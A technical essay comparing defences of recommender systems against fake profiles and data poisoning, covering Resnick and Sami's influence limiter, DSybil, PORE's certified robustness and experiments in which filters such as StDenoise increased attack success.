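The table continues Ben's example. The last column shows how much less error Ana's predictions would have had if his ratings had taken full effect from the start.

| Fake profiles, $n$ | Tolerated damage, $c$ | Allowance | Correct ratings before full effect | Extra error from limiting Ben |
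|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 13 | 2.25 |

To protect against a hundred times as many fake profiles, the limiter needs only seven more ratings from Ben before it gives him full influence, because his limit roughly doubles each time he is right. Resnick and Sami proved more generally that the limiter discards information of order $\log(n/c)$ at most over all the items a genuine rater rates. With $c = 1$, going from 100 to 10,000 fake profiles doubles the logarithm. This loss applies to each genuine rater separately, so a shop's total loss grows with the number of newcomers.

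Resnick and Sami (2008) proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that every $(n, c)$-robust recommender must, in the worst case, discard information of order $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. A summary from their research programme, IGERT's *Game theory to analyze online recommender systems*, puts the amount at about $\log n$. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a constant factor, so a better algorithm might avoid part of this loss.

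The proof uses an attack in which fake profiles rate at random, and it depends on the difficulty of telling an informed newcomer from a lucky one. Suppose 100 fake profiles rate every product by tossing a coin. About 12 of them will have a perfect record after three products, and one or two after six. A recommender that gave full influence to anyone with three correct ratings would therefore give it to about a dozen fake profiles. To be robust, it has to make Ben wait longer for full influence too. With 10,000 fake profiles, it takes 13 products before only about one perfect record is left. Real people are sometimes wrong about what Ana likes, so in practice it takes even longer to tell them from random raters.

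Since $\log(n/c)$ has no upper limit, a recommender that could withstand any number of fake profiles would have to ignore genuine raters completely. Such a system is easy to build by discarding all ratings and recommending items arbitrarily, but its recommendations would be useless.

### Damage that the accounts miss

The guarantee covers only the damage that the limiter records, and it records nothing until Ana rates the item. If she never does, whoever submitted a fake rating loses no reputation. This helps attackers who want to push a competitor's product down. Suppose fake profiles lower the prediction for a tuner that Ana would have loved, and it drops off her list. She never tries it, so the limiter never records the damage. Resnick and Sami mention selection bias of this general kind as a problem for future work.

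The inequality above also assumes that Ana rates one item before the next rating takes effect. If she rates nothing for a month, a fake profile with an allowance of 0.01 could rate 100 products during that month and do up to 1.0 of damage. The platform could prevent this by setting aside part of the allowance for each item she hasn't rated yet, but then genuine raters would run out of influence sooner.

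The accounts also charge a rating only for the change it makes when it arrives. But a fake rating can do harm later by altering how the recommender interprets other people's ratings. If this makes Cleo's next rating move a prediction the wrong way, the limiter charges the error to Cleo. Resnick and Sami acknowledge this gap and consider it more serious for recommenders than for markets, because recommenders often use well-known algorithms whose responses an attacker can predict.

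Attackers can also exploit the credit that raters get for moving a prediction first. In *DSybil*, a 2009 paper on a rival design, Yu, Shi and colleagues point out that fake profiles can rush to cast the first votes on items that were going to be popular anyway. Suppose Ben already has full influence and his ratings move predictions to 0.8, whatever they were before. A fake profile rates six good products a few minutes before he does. Each rating moves the prediction the right way, and over the six ratings the profile's limit grows from 0.01 to 0.41, just as Ben's did. Ana gains nothing from this, because Ben would have corrected the predictions himself. The profile then uses up its credit to raise the prediction for a bad product that Ben hasn't rated from 0.5 to 0.81.

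The net damage in the accounts is 0.01, but Ana has lost 0.41 compared with a shop that had no fake profiles. The attacker can repeat this for as long as easy products keep arriving, so $c$ doesn't cap the loss that matters to her. This seems to me the most damaging of the objections, although the attack takes more effort than an ordinary one.

### Compared with having no limiter

Even if every item gets rated promptly, $(n, c)$-robustness doesn't show that the limiter makes a recommender less vulnerable. The limiter makes predictions less accurate by restricting genuine raters' influence, and $c$ bounds changes from that less accurate starting point. An undefended system has no such bound, but its initial predictions may be better.

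Suppose Ana likes six products in a row. Ben rates each one, and a single fake profile rates it after him. Without the limiter, Ben's rating moves the prediction to 0.8. If the shop's ordinary algorithm gives new profiles so little weight that the fake one can lower the prediction by only 0.1, the total error over the six products is 0.54. With the limiter set for $n = 100$ and $c = 1$, the total error is 1.10 even before the fake profile does anything, because Ben is still earning his influence. If harm means Ana's total error, the limiter has doubled the vulnerability.

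If the fake profile could lower the prediction to 0.2, the result would reverse. The total would be 3.84 without the limiter and at most 1.11 with it.

The limiter also helps more over time. Ben's waiting period adds to Ana's error only once, whereas in an undefended shop the fake profile adds to it on every product. Even with the weak fake profile, Ana's total error is lower with the limiter from the eighteenth product onward. A site whose users leave after rating three products may be better off without the limiter.

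Some recommenders already limit manipulation without any added filter. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) proves a bound for a family of algorithms that it calls linear:

$$\text{distortion} \;\le\; \frac{1}{m} \ln \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the data that comes from manipulators and $m$ is the number of products the user has already rated. With 10% false data, the bound is 0.105 after one rating and 0.005 after 20. As Ana rates more products, it becomes clearer whether she resembles the genuine users or the invented ones, and the algorithm gives the invented ones less weight. The bound holds against every strategy, including coordinated ones. Distortion is a different measure from Resnick and Sami's damage, so the numbers can't be compared directly. But the limiter has less room to improve these algorithms, especially for users who have rated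 many products.

### DSybil and unlimited fake identities

Resnick and Sami's result seems to rule out Yu and colleagues' claim that DSybil defends against an unlimited number of fake identities over time. DSybil is named after sybil attacks, in which one person operates many accounts.

DSybil is for sites such as Digg, where users vote for news stories they like, and it treats every story as simply good or bad for a given reader. Each voter has a trust score with respect to Ana, and everyone starts at zero. If the voters for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, the story counts as "overwhelming". (The numbers here follow the settings that Yu and colleagues use, with the threshold scaled to 1.) Each time Ana wants a story, DSybil shows her any overwhelming one. If there are none, it picks a story at random, ignoring the votes. What happens next depends on her verdict:

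| Ana's verdict | Story was overwhelming | Story was not overwhelming |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No change | Voters with zero trust share 0.5 equally, then every voter's trust doubles |
| Bad | Every voter's trust halves | Every voter's trust halves |

If ten unknown people vote for a random story and Ana likes it, each gets 0.05 trust, which doubles to 0.1. Their combined trust is now 1, so their votes will be overwhelming on the next story all ten vote for. If 990 fake profiles had also voted for the first story, each of the ten would have only 0.001.

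The top left cell of the table shows why voters can't gain trust by rushing to vote for popular stories. If a story already has enough support from people Ana trusts, an extra vote doesn't help her, so nobody gains trust from it. Yu and colleagues show that if the rule instead rewarded votes for any good story, all $M$ fake profiles could vote for good stories until they were fully trusted, and then each could get one bad story recommended, for a loss proportional to $M$. Under the strict rule, however, fake profiles with some trust can give a good story so much support that honest voters can't gain trust by voting for it. Yu and colleagues call this a choking attack. Ana is reading good stories while it happens, and the proof allows for it.

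### How the DSybil bound works

The guarantee depends on how honest people vote. Yu and colleagues assume that some honest voters, called guides, share Ana's taste and seldom vote for stories she would consider bad. They define $D$ as the smallest number of guides who together have voted for at least a given share of the good stories, such as 60%. $D$ is small if a few guides vote a lot.

Now consider the times when Ana reads a good story that was not overwhelming and that one of these $D$ guides had voted for. Each time, that guide's trust at least doubles. It starts no lower than $0.5/(W+M)$, where $W$ and $M$ are the largest numbers of honest and fake voters on any one story, and it can never exceed 2. Each guide can therefore go through about $\log_2 4(W+M)$ doublings, after which such occasions must stop. Ana may read some bad stories while DSybil is still picking at random, but the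 random picks also find the guides' stories at a steady rate. If fake profiles make a bad story overwhelming and she reads it, they lose at least 0.5 of trust between them, and they can regain it only through good stories that were not overwhelming. Putting these together gives

$$\text{expected bad stories} \;\le\; \frac{1+2p}{p f}\; D\, \big\lceil \log_2 4(W+M) \big\rceil$$

where $p$ is the smallest share of stories that are good in any round and $f$ is the share of good stories that the $D$ guides cover.

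Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the size of the attack. With $W$ at 30,720, the largest count in the Digg data, raising $M$ from a thousand to ten billion increases the last factor from 17 to 36.

### Does the assumption about voters hold?

Yu and colleagues tested their assumption on a year of Digg data, with 496,622 users and about 45 million votes on 36,103 stories. They supposed that one user in 100 shares Ana's taste. Fewer than five of these users were enough to cover 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240. When they removed the 100 heaviest voters, $D$ stayed around five, so the result didn't depend on a few very active users.

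The data contain no information about taste, so Yu and colleagues chose the like-minded users at random. Real people with the same taste may all overlook the same stories, which would make $D$ larger.

They then calculated a worst case for a reader who picks 20 stories a day from 100 good ones and 100 bad ones. If each story can get up to ten billion fake votes, compared with an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of what she reads is bad. Choosing at random would make it 50%. The figure falls to 6% if she used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% if she used it for a month. With no attack, it is 1.3% in their experiments. They didn't test an undefended recommender on the same data, but one that ranks stories by counting votes would fail against ten billion fake votes.

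### Why the two results agree

DSybil allows an unlimited number of fake identities over time but at most $M$ of them on any one story, and its bound grows with $\log M$. If $M$ were also unlimited, a guide's share of trust would shrink to zero and DSybil would learn nothing from honest voters, as Resnick and Sami's theorem implies.

Yu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with a similar argument. Each round has one good story and one bad one, and half of the remaining identities vote for each, so no algorithm can pick the good story more reliably than a coin toss. The fake identities that voted for the bad story then drop out, and the rest split again. This can go on for $\log_2 M$ rounds, and Ana reads a bad story in half of them on average.

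DSybil can cope with endless replacements because a new profile brings no trust of its own. It can only claim a share of a fixed amount, and the assumption about guides limits how often DSybil hands out that amount. Under the influence limiter, every new profile adds its own allowance, so total damage grows with the number of profiles that ever join. However, the limiter doesn't rely on an assumption about guides. If nobody like Ana votes much, $D$ is large and DSybil's bound is weak, but the limiter's ceiling still holds for the damage it counts.

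DSybil still needs a way to keep $M$ finite. Yu and colleagues suggest that once a story has more than, say, a billion votes, each identity should have to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. Casting ten billion votes on a story would then take roughly a million hijacked computers. They also consider DSybil unsuitable for sites like Netflix and Amazon, where people expect finer distinctions than good and bad.

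How long people stay matters more for DSybil than how many there are. If honest users cast twice as many votes over their lifetimes, $D$ and the bound both fall by about half. Doubling the number of honest users while everyone votes as before reduces only the logarithm, by about 1.

### When feedback is scarce

Both designs depend on Ana repeatedly judging the same people's advice. In a large marketplace, she may never see two reviews by the same person. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses this case with a protocol that filters proposed interactions, such as a user's plan to buy from a certain merchant. Under this protocol, any group of honest users does nearly as well as if they had known in advance which merchants were good for them.

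Christiano's guarantee is weaker than the limiter's because the harm it allows grows with the number of interactions per user, $k$, whereas the limiter's allowance per profile is fixed. Each dishonest user can harm the honest ones by an amount of order $k^{2/3}$, and Christiano proves that no protocol can reduce this below order $k^{1/2}$, which also grows with $k$. For $k = 1{,}000$, these are about 100 and 32, ignoring constants. His benchmark is an ideal group of honest users, so his result, like the limiter's ceiling, does not show how a defended system compares with an undefended one.

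Other designs restrict newcomers without waiting for feedback. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together. The protocol gives every new identity the same small voting weight, but the paper acknowledges that enough fake identities can still outweigh established agents.

The video-rating site Tournesol caps newcomers as a group.

Tournesol asks volunteers which of two YouTube videos they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind it, which trusts people who have an email address from a known institution or whom trusted users vouch for. However many people without enough trust vote on a video, the extra voting weight the system gives them can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted users' total weight.

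Suppose trusted users with a combined weight of 30 have rated a video. The extra weight is then at most 5. Five genuine newcomers with no trust would each get a full vote. If 995 fake accounts join them, each of the 1,000 untrusted accounts gets 0.005 of a vote. The fakes together have less than 5 votes against the trusted users' 30, so the cap works, but the genuine newcomers have lost almost all their influence. Trusted users keep theirs because the system has evidence about them from outside the ratings.

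Payments can also supply such evidence. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers in markets where AI agents buy services by tracing chains of past payments back to sellers and buyers the customer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating standard collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users chose.

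## PORE: recommendations certified against fake users, and where a filter may be added

The influence limiter can't assess a rater until Ana has rated the same items, but *PORE* doesn't need her feedback. It trains many recommenders, each on a small random group of users, and combines their votes on what to show her. If there are only a few fake users, most small groups contain none of them. From the vote counts, the platform can compute how much of her list would remain under any attack with a given number of fake users.

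### Pairs of guitarists

Suppose the guitar shop has ten customers besides Ana. Seven have exactly Ben's ratings, which favour the tuner over the capo, and the other three favour the capo. The shop forms every pair of customers and runs its ordinary recommender on each pair separately. Ana is in ten of these pairs, one with each other customer, and only the results from those pairs count as votes for her list. The tuner wins by seven votes to three.

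Each fake profile adds one new pair containing Ana and leaves the old pairs unchanged. Three fake profiles can therefore raise the capo to at most six votes, whatever ratings they enter. The tuner still wins with seven, but a fourth fake profile could produce a tie.

PORE applies this idea to top-N lists. A recommender is $(e, r)$-provably robust for a user $u$ if

$$\min_{|P| \le e} \left| I_u \cap L_u(D \cup P) \right| \ge r$$

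where $D$ is the genuine data, $P$ is any set of at most $e$ fake profiles, $L_u(S)$ is the user's top-N list when the recommender learns from $S$, and $I_u$ is a set of items chosen in advance. If $I_u$ is her list without an attack, then at least $r$ of its $N$ items must stay on it. If $I_u$ is a set of items she is known to like, then at least $r$ of them must appear. The guitar shop's system is (3, 1)-provably robust for Ana, with $N = 1$. The attacker may know every rating and the whole algorithm, and each fake user may rate the entire catalogue.

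### Counting the poisoned groups

Let the shop have $q$ genuine users and draw groups of $s$. Ana belongs to $\binom{q-1}{s-1}$ clean groups. With $e$ fake users, the number of additional groups that contain her is

$$E = \binom{q+e-1}{s-1} - \binom{q-1}{s-1}.$$

Each of these groups contains at least one fake user, so in the worst case the attacker controls its votes. The clean groups vote as before. If item $i$ has $V_i$ clean votes and item $j$ has $V_j$, then $i$ is certain to stay ahead whenever $V_i > V_j + E$. The published proof uses a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on distinguishing two probability distributions, but for two items it reduces to comparing these counts.

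MovieLens-100k, one of PORE's test datasets, has 943 users. The table shows how many poisoned groups Ana would belong to for every 100 clean ones.

| Fake users | Groups of 50 | Groups of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 27 |
| 3 | 17 | 103 |
| 5 | 31 | 226 |
| 10 | 70 | 957 |

Smaller groups tolerate more fake users, but each recommender then has less data to learn from.

With groups of 200, three fake users are enough for the poisoned groups to outnumber the clean ones, by 103 to 100. PORE can still guarantee something at that point because each group has a fixed number of votes, one by default in its experiments, so the outside items cannot each collect all of the poisoned votes. To remove every good item from a list of ten, the attacker has to put ten outside items ahead of them, and 103 votes split ten ways come to about ten each. If the outside items start with no votes, at least one good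 item will therefore stay on the list as long as one has the votes of 11 of every 100 clean groups.

This step is PORE's main advance on *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020), which proved a similar guarantee for classifiers. The PORE team adapted that guarantee to recommenders by considering each item separately, but the guaranteed performance on MovieLens-10M fell to zero with a single fake user.

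No platform can train a recommender on every possible group, so PORE draws random groups, 100,000 in most of its experiments, and computes statistical bounds on the vote shares. It sets the bounds so that the chance of a wrong $r$ for even one user is at most 0.1%. The calculation also needs a set of ratings without fake users, which a platform already under attack may not have.

### How much survives

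The guaranteed part of the list shrinks quickly. In *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared PORE with their own certificate on MovieLens-100k, using lists of ten films. They measured certified precision, the share of the list guaranteed to be films from the user's held-out ratings.

| Fake users | PORE | Node-aware bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
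| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Without an attack, PORE's lists contain about two such films on average. With three fake users, PORE guarantees an average of at least 0.56 such films per list. With ten, which is about 1% of all users, the guarantee falls to 0.15. These are lower limits, so a real attack might do far less damage.

Lai and colleagues get higher values by assuming a weaker attacker, whose fake users rate at most ten films each. PORE lets each fake user rate all 1,682 films, which would add 1.7% to the number of genuine ratings. Lai and colleagues' method votes over random copies of the data, each made by deleting some users and some of the remaining users' ratings. A fake user has no effect on a copy if the user or all ten of their ratings have been deleted. With ten fake users, a copy that drops 90% of users and 80% of the remaining ratings has a 39% chance of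 being unaffected by any of them. Dropping only users would make it 35%.

PORE reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. For a standard item-based recommender, precision without an attack rose from 33.1% to 33.3% on MovieLens-100k and fell from 27.0% to 26.3% on MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users. The largest relative loss was with another algorithm, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, whose recall fell from 18.2% to 17.3% on the smaller dataset. These tests used groups of 300 and 1,000 users, whereas the certified results used 200 and 500 by default. Accuracy was similar across group sizes in PORE's experiments, so the mismatch probably matters little. Computing time is a more serious drawback, because the platform has to train thousands of recommenders. On MovieLens-10M, PORE reduced the number of groups from 100,000 to 1,000.

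These results don't prove that PORE is less vulnerable than a single recommender trained on all the data. The single recommender lacks PORE's guaranteed minimum, but it might still do better against its own worst attack.

### A promoted item can still get in

An attacker who wants to promote the capo needs only one place on each list. PORE could guarantee nine of the ten items on every user's list while the capo takes the tenth place on all of them, giving a target hit ratio of 1. Only a guarantee with $r = N$, and with $I_u$ as the clean list, would rule this out.

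PORE covers attacks that aim to lower the general quality of recommendations and leaves promotion attacks to future work. Promotion attacks can need very few accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) raised a target item's exposure with fake users equal to 0.05% of the user base, or about three accounts in a dataset the size of MovieLens-1M. Its fake profiles use a second item to connect the target to the intended audience.

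PORE's theorem gives a weak guarantee against promotion, because it allows any choice of $I_u$. Let $I_u$ be the whole catalogue except the capo. If $r = N$ for this set, all $N$ places go to other items, so the capo stays off the list. This requires at least $N$ other items to each lead the capo by more than $E$ clean votes.

With PORE's default settings, this condition can't hold for a list of ten. One fake user adds 27 poisoned groups for every 100 clean ones. Each group votes for only one item, so ten items can't each have more than 27 of 100 votes. If every group voted for ten items instead, the condition could hold for users whose groups mostly agree. Nobody seems to have measured how many such users there are.

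### A filter inside each group

PORE's guarantee holds for any base recommender, including one that filters its data before training. So the shop can draw the groups from the full data, filter each group separately, and train on what is left. A group without fake users produces the same votes under every attack, whatever the filter does to it, and the number of poisoned groups doesn't change.

The filter must use only data from the group it is filtering and anything the shop fixed before the attack. If its definition of a normal user came from the whole dataset, a single fake profile could affect every group.

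The shop also has to recompute $r$ with the filter, because the filter may change the votes. If the filter often removes people with Ana's tastes, the items she likes will get fewer votes, and $r$ may fall. If it deletes Ana from a group, that group casts no vote on what to recommend to her.

No newer certificate against fake users in recommenders appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, but recent work adds filters to certified systems. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers for networks such as citations between papers. These classifiers vote over many randomly altered copies of the network. Repairing each copy before classification leaves the existing certificates valid, for the same reason as in PORE. Lai and colleagues also prove that the system can discard unreliable votes and still have a certificate, provided the rule for discarding them uses only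 the altered copy.

On one citation network, against attacks that insert up to 20 links, the two steps together raised the share of provably correct predictions from 14.7% to 72.6%. Much of this gain came from undoing random changes that the method itself had made. PORE selects users at random but doesn't alter their ratings, so a filter inside its groups would have no such changes to undo and would probably help less.

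Small groups can also hide an attack from the filter. If 50 fake accounts join 943 genuine users, a random group of 200 contains about ten of them. A detector that looks for large numbers of similar accounts may miss those ten, even if it would have caught all 50 together.

### A filter before the groups are drawn

Suppose the guitar shop installs a detector that treats eight or more accounts with identical ratings as the work of one person and deletes them all. On clean data it deletes nobody, because only seven customers have Ben's ratings. The capo's seller now opens one account and copies those ratings exactly, including the low score for his own capo.

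There are now eight identical accounts, and the detector deletes all of them. Ana is left with the three customers who favour the capo, so the capo wins 3–0. One fake profile has changed her list even though the detector caught it, when three could not have done so without the detector.

| Position of the detector | Votes for the tuner | Votes for the capo |
|---|---|---|
| No detector, no fake profile | 7 | 3 |
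| No detector, one copied profile | 8 | 3 |
| Inside each pair, one copied profile | 8 | 3 |
| Before the pairs are drawn, one copied profile | 0 | 3 |

Inside the pairs the detector is harmless because it never sees eight accounts at once, but for the same reason it is useless there.

PORE's certificate fails here because it assumes that every clean group survives the attack. Once a filter can delete genuine users, the calculation has to include the votes that disappear with them. Suppose it deletes $d$ genuine users other than Ana and leaves $e$ fake ones. The number of clean groups she loses is

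$$L = \binom{q-1}{s-1} - \binom{q-d-1}{s-1}$$

and the number of poisoned groups she gains is

$$E_d = \binom{q-d+e-1}{s-1} - \binom{q-d-1}{s-1}.$$

In the worst case all the lost groups had voted for item $i$ and all the new ones vote for item $j$. Item $i$ is therefore certain to stay ahead only if

$$V_i - V_j > L + E_d.$$

For pairs, this simplifies to a lead of more than $d + e$ votes. With 943 users and groups of 200, the required lead is 27 votes per 100 clean groups if there is one fake user and no deletions. If the fake user also gets one genuine user deleted, the required lead is 42. To use the formula as a certificate, the shop needs a limit on $d$ that holds under every attack, as in the earlier bound on adding $k$ profiles and deleting $d$. It must also check every smaller number of deletions. The filter must never delete Ana, since PORE makes recommendations only for users in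 the data.

PORE's published theorem covers only added users. Jia and colleagues' theorem for classifiers also covers deletions and changes, and it counts replacing a training example as a single change. If $e$ fake examples get past a filter that wrongly deletes $d$ genuine ones, the total number of changes is therefore the larger of $e$ and $d$. The tolerance depends on what the attacker can do. One case is a classifier with 60,000 training examples and groups of 100, in which 90% of the groups vote for the winning category and 10% for the next.

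| Changes allowed | Number tolerated |
|---|---|
| Only deletions | 957 |
| Only additions | 353 |
| Any mixture | 305 |

This classifier could withstand 300 fake examples and a filter that deletes up to 300 genuine ones. In Jia and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, 91.1% of test predictions were provably correct after any 100 changes to the training data.

Some filters can be applied before PORE forms its groups without weakening its guarantee. A fixed rule that is applied to each account separately keeps the same genuine users whatever the attack, so the shop can compute the certificate on those users, and $e$ fake accounts still add at most $e$ rows. A limit on ratings per account is one such rule, and it could enforce the assumption behind node-aware bi-smoothing. But genuine users in MovieLens-100k rated 106 films on average, so a limit of ten would discard most of their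 ratings.

The same problem arises in data privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record barely affects what a program publishes. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) shows that preparing the data can undermine this guarantee if the preparation depends on the data. Among other steps, it examines duplicate removal, which resembles the guitar shop's detector. *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses a filter that deletes records at random but is more likely to delete unusual ones. This deletion also changes the guarantee of the step that follows, so the operator has to recalculate it for the two steps together.

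### A bound for linear recommenders

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Xiang Yan and Benjamin Van Roy, gives a bound on distortion that doesn't require thousands of separate recommenders. The bound is $\frac{1}{m} \ln \frac{1}{1-r}$, where $r$ is again the manipulators' share of the profiles and $m$ is the number of products Ana has rated. It covers algorithms that assign a probability to every set of ratings a user might give. Such an algorithm is linear if the probabilities it learns from two datasets combined are the average of those it learns from each, weighted by the number of profiles. Training a linear algorithm on honest and manipulated profiles together therefore produces a mixture with weight $1 - r$ on the honest model and weight $r$ on the manipulators' model.

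Distortion measures how far the predictions for the products are from those the algorithm would have made from honest data alone. It is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions for each product, averaged over the $m$ products. The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The expectation assumes that Ana's ratings follow the honest model.

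The bound holds because the honest model has weight $1 - r$ in the mixture, so any sequence of ratings is at least $1 - r$ times as probable under the mixture as under the honest model. This limits the divergence for the whole sequence, which is the sum of the expected divergences for the individual products, to $\ln(1/(1-r))$. This limit doesn't depend on how many products Ana rates, so the limit on the average per product falls as she rates more.

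With 10% fake profiles and 20 ratings, the bound is about 0.005. Manipulation then lowers the average accuracy of predicting whether Ana will like a product by at most about five percentage points, for example from 80% to 75%. Yan and Van Roy also tested the bound on Netflix ratings, with fake profiles that promoted half of the films. A linear algorithm stayed below the bound, but a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar users, far exceeded it.

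Like PORE's certificate, the bound doesn't protect against the promotion of a single item. Suppose manipulators supply 10% of the profiles, imitate honest users on 19 products, and praise the twentieth. Ana's first 19 ratings don't help distinguish the manipulators' profiles from honest ones, so those profiles keep their 10% weight. If the honest model gives her a 20% chance of liking the last product, the mixture gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 28%, which may be enough to put the product on her list. Yan and Van Roy chose an average because a platform doesn't know how many manipulators there are or which products they want to promote.

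A filter that deletes only fake profiles tightens the bound. With 900 honest profiles and 100 fake ones, deleting half the fake ones lowers the bound after 20 ratings from 0.0053 to 0.0027. Deleting honest profiles can invalidate the bound, because the proof depends on the honest model keeping its full share of the mixture. If the filter removes everyone with Ana's tastes, the remaining data may give her ratings a probability of zero, and the divergence from the honest model then has no upper bound.

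## Recommendation experiments in which a filter raised the attack's success

In the guitar shop example, a filter that deletes genuine customers can make the capo seller's attack succeed, and experiments on real data have produced similar results. On Yelp data, a filter called StDenoise more than tripled the success of one attack and made another almost nine times as successful, but it cut the success of a cruder attack by 85%.

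These figures come from *Improving the Shortest Plank*, in which Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to test their own defence, which changes how the recommender trains. They included StDenoise and two fraud detectors as baselines, so they had less reason to make those perform well.

### Four attacks on obscure items

Zhang and colleagues used check-ins from the social network Gowalla (29,858 users), businesses from Yelp (31,668 users) and clicks on news articles from the MIND dataset (141,920 users). They tested matrix factorisation and LightGCN, which treats the data as a network linking users to the items they chose. LightGCN builds each user's vector partly from that user's items, the other users who chose them, and so on along the links.

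The attacker adds fake users equal to 1% of the user base, about 317 accounts on Yelp, to promote five obscure items. Without an attack, the target hit ratio is zero, even for recommendation lists of 50 items. In the random attack, the fake users interact with the targets and with randomly chosen items. The bandwagon attack also uses popular items. The other two attacks, Rev and DP, use optimisation to find fake profiles that promote the targets. None of the attackers has access to the recommender's internals.

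The table gives target hit ratios in percent for LightGCN. GraphRfi, in the last column, is the fraud detector that reduces the weight of suspicious users.

| Dataset | Attack | Undefended | StDenoise | GraphRfi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Random | 0.381 | 0.058 | 0.434 |
| | Bandwagon | 1.286 | 1.609 | 0.958 |
| | DP | 0.451 | 3.939 | 0.581 |
| | Rev | 1.761 | 5.965 | 1.597 |
| Gowalla | Random | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
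| | Bandwagon | 0.639 | 0.334 | 0.710 |
| | DP | 0.231 | 0.585 | 0.228 |
| | Rev | 0.718 | 1.304 | 0.564 |

StDenoise made all four attacks against matrix factorisation on Gowalla more successful, raising their hit ratios by 35% to 45%. It did better on MIND, where it cut the bandwagon attack's hit ratio against matrix factorisation from 0.169% to 0.040%. It raised the hit ratio in 15 of the 22 combinations of dataset, recommender and attack (Rev ran out of memory on MIND) and lowered it in the other seven.

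One of those seven falls is doubtful. *Improving the Shortest Plank* gives a hit ratio of 0.015 ± 0.038% for the random attack on Yelp with matrix factorisation and StDenoise, down from 0.035% without a filter. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, gives 0.108 ± 0.038% for the same test. The error ranges are identical, so one of the averages is probably a misprint. The 0.108% figure looks more plausible, because a hit ratio can't be negative and an average of 0.015% would be small for such a wide range. The other matrix-factorisation figures for StDenoise and GraphRfi match across the two papers, so the second is not an independent replication.

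### What each filter discards

StDenoise looks at individual interactions. For each recorded pair of a user and an item, it compares the user's vector with the item's vector and uses the similarity to decide whether the interaction is noise. One of the two methods it draws on is RGCF, which *Proactive Dimension-Adaptive Denoising for Graph Collaborative Filtering via Representation Coherence* (2026) describes as pruning unreliable links between users and items. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) sets out a simple rule of this type. It scores each recorded pair by

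$$s_{ui} = \mathbf{e}_u^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{e}_i,$$

the product of the two vectors, and deletes the lowest-scoring $r$% of pairs. If Ana has bought guitar equipment for years and once clicked on a garden hose, that click would be among the first to go.

Such a rule suits accidental clicks and the random attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute StDenoise's success against the random attack to the fact that its profiles combine unrelated items. An optimised profile, however, may consist entirely of combinations that the recommender rates as plausible.

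*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced GraphRfi, which judges whole accounts. GraphRfi considers features such as how many products a user has rated, how varied the ratings are, and whether the first and last reviews fall on the same day. It also considers how badly the recommender predicts the user's ratings, on the theory that genuine users are fairly predictable. Its designers chose to reduce the weight of suspicious users rather than delete them, because mistaken deletions can do more harm than good.

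Some of these features can't help with Gowalla's check-ins, which have no stars or review text. In the 2024 comparison, GraphRfi was also trained to recognise fraud using only the random attack. The hit ratio rose in seven of the 22 combinations, including Yelp against the random attack, the type it had trained on. The other detector, LLM4Dec, uses a language model and needs item text, so Zhang and colleagues ran it only on MIND. It didn't raise the hit ratio in any of its six tests, and it halved the bandwagon attack's success against matrix factorisation.

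### The strongest attack the experimenters tried

The next table gives the highest hit ratio that any of the tested attacks reached against each system, in percent.

| Dataset and recommender | Undefended | StDenoise | GraphRfi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | 0.246 | 0.355 | 0.206 |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.718 | 1.304 | 0.710 |
| Yelp, matrix factorisation | 0.223 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
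| Yelp, LightGCN | 1.761 | 5.965 | 1.597 |
| MIND, matrix factorisation | 0.169 | 0.040 | 0.189 |
| MIND, LightGCN | 0.149 | 0.164 | 0.093 |

StDenoise raised the maximum attack success in five of the six settings, and GraphRfi lowered it in five. On this evidence, GraphRfi is the better choice for an operator, although several of its improvements are tiny and it performs worse against attacks designed to target it.

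These figures are maxima over three or four attacks, and an untried attack might reach 6% on the undefended Yelp recommender. Nobody designed the attacks in the table to counter StDenoise, so its true maximum could also be well above 5.965%. The paper reports an adaptive version of the DP attack, but only against the group's own defence and the best competing defence, on Gowalla with matrix factorisation.

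### Why the filter might help the attacker

Zhang and colleagues observe that denoising may increase an attack's success but don't explain why. The explanations below are inferences.

Filtering may have helped the attack by removing genuine data, leaving less to counter the fake data. Some of what StDenoise discarded was evidently useful. With no attack, it lowered the share of users' held-out choices that reached the top 20 by 8% on Gowalla and 6% on MIND, both with matrix factorisation, though overall ranking quality on Gowalla, measured by nDCG, improved.

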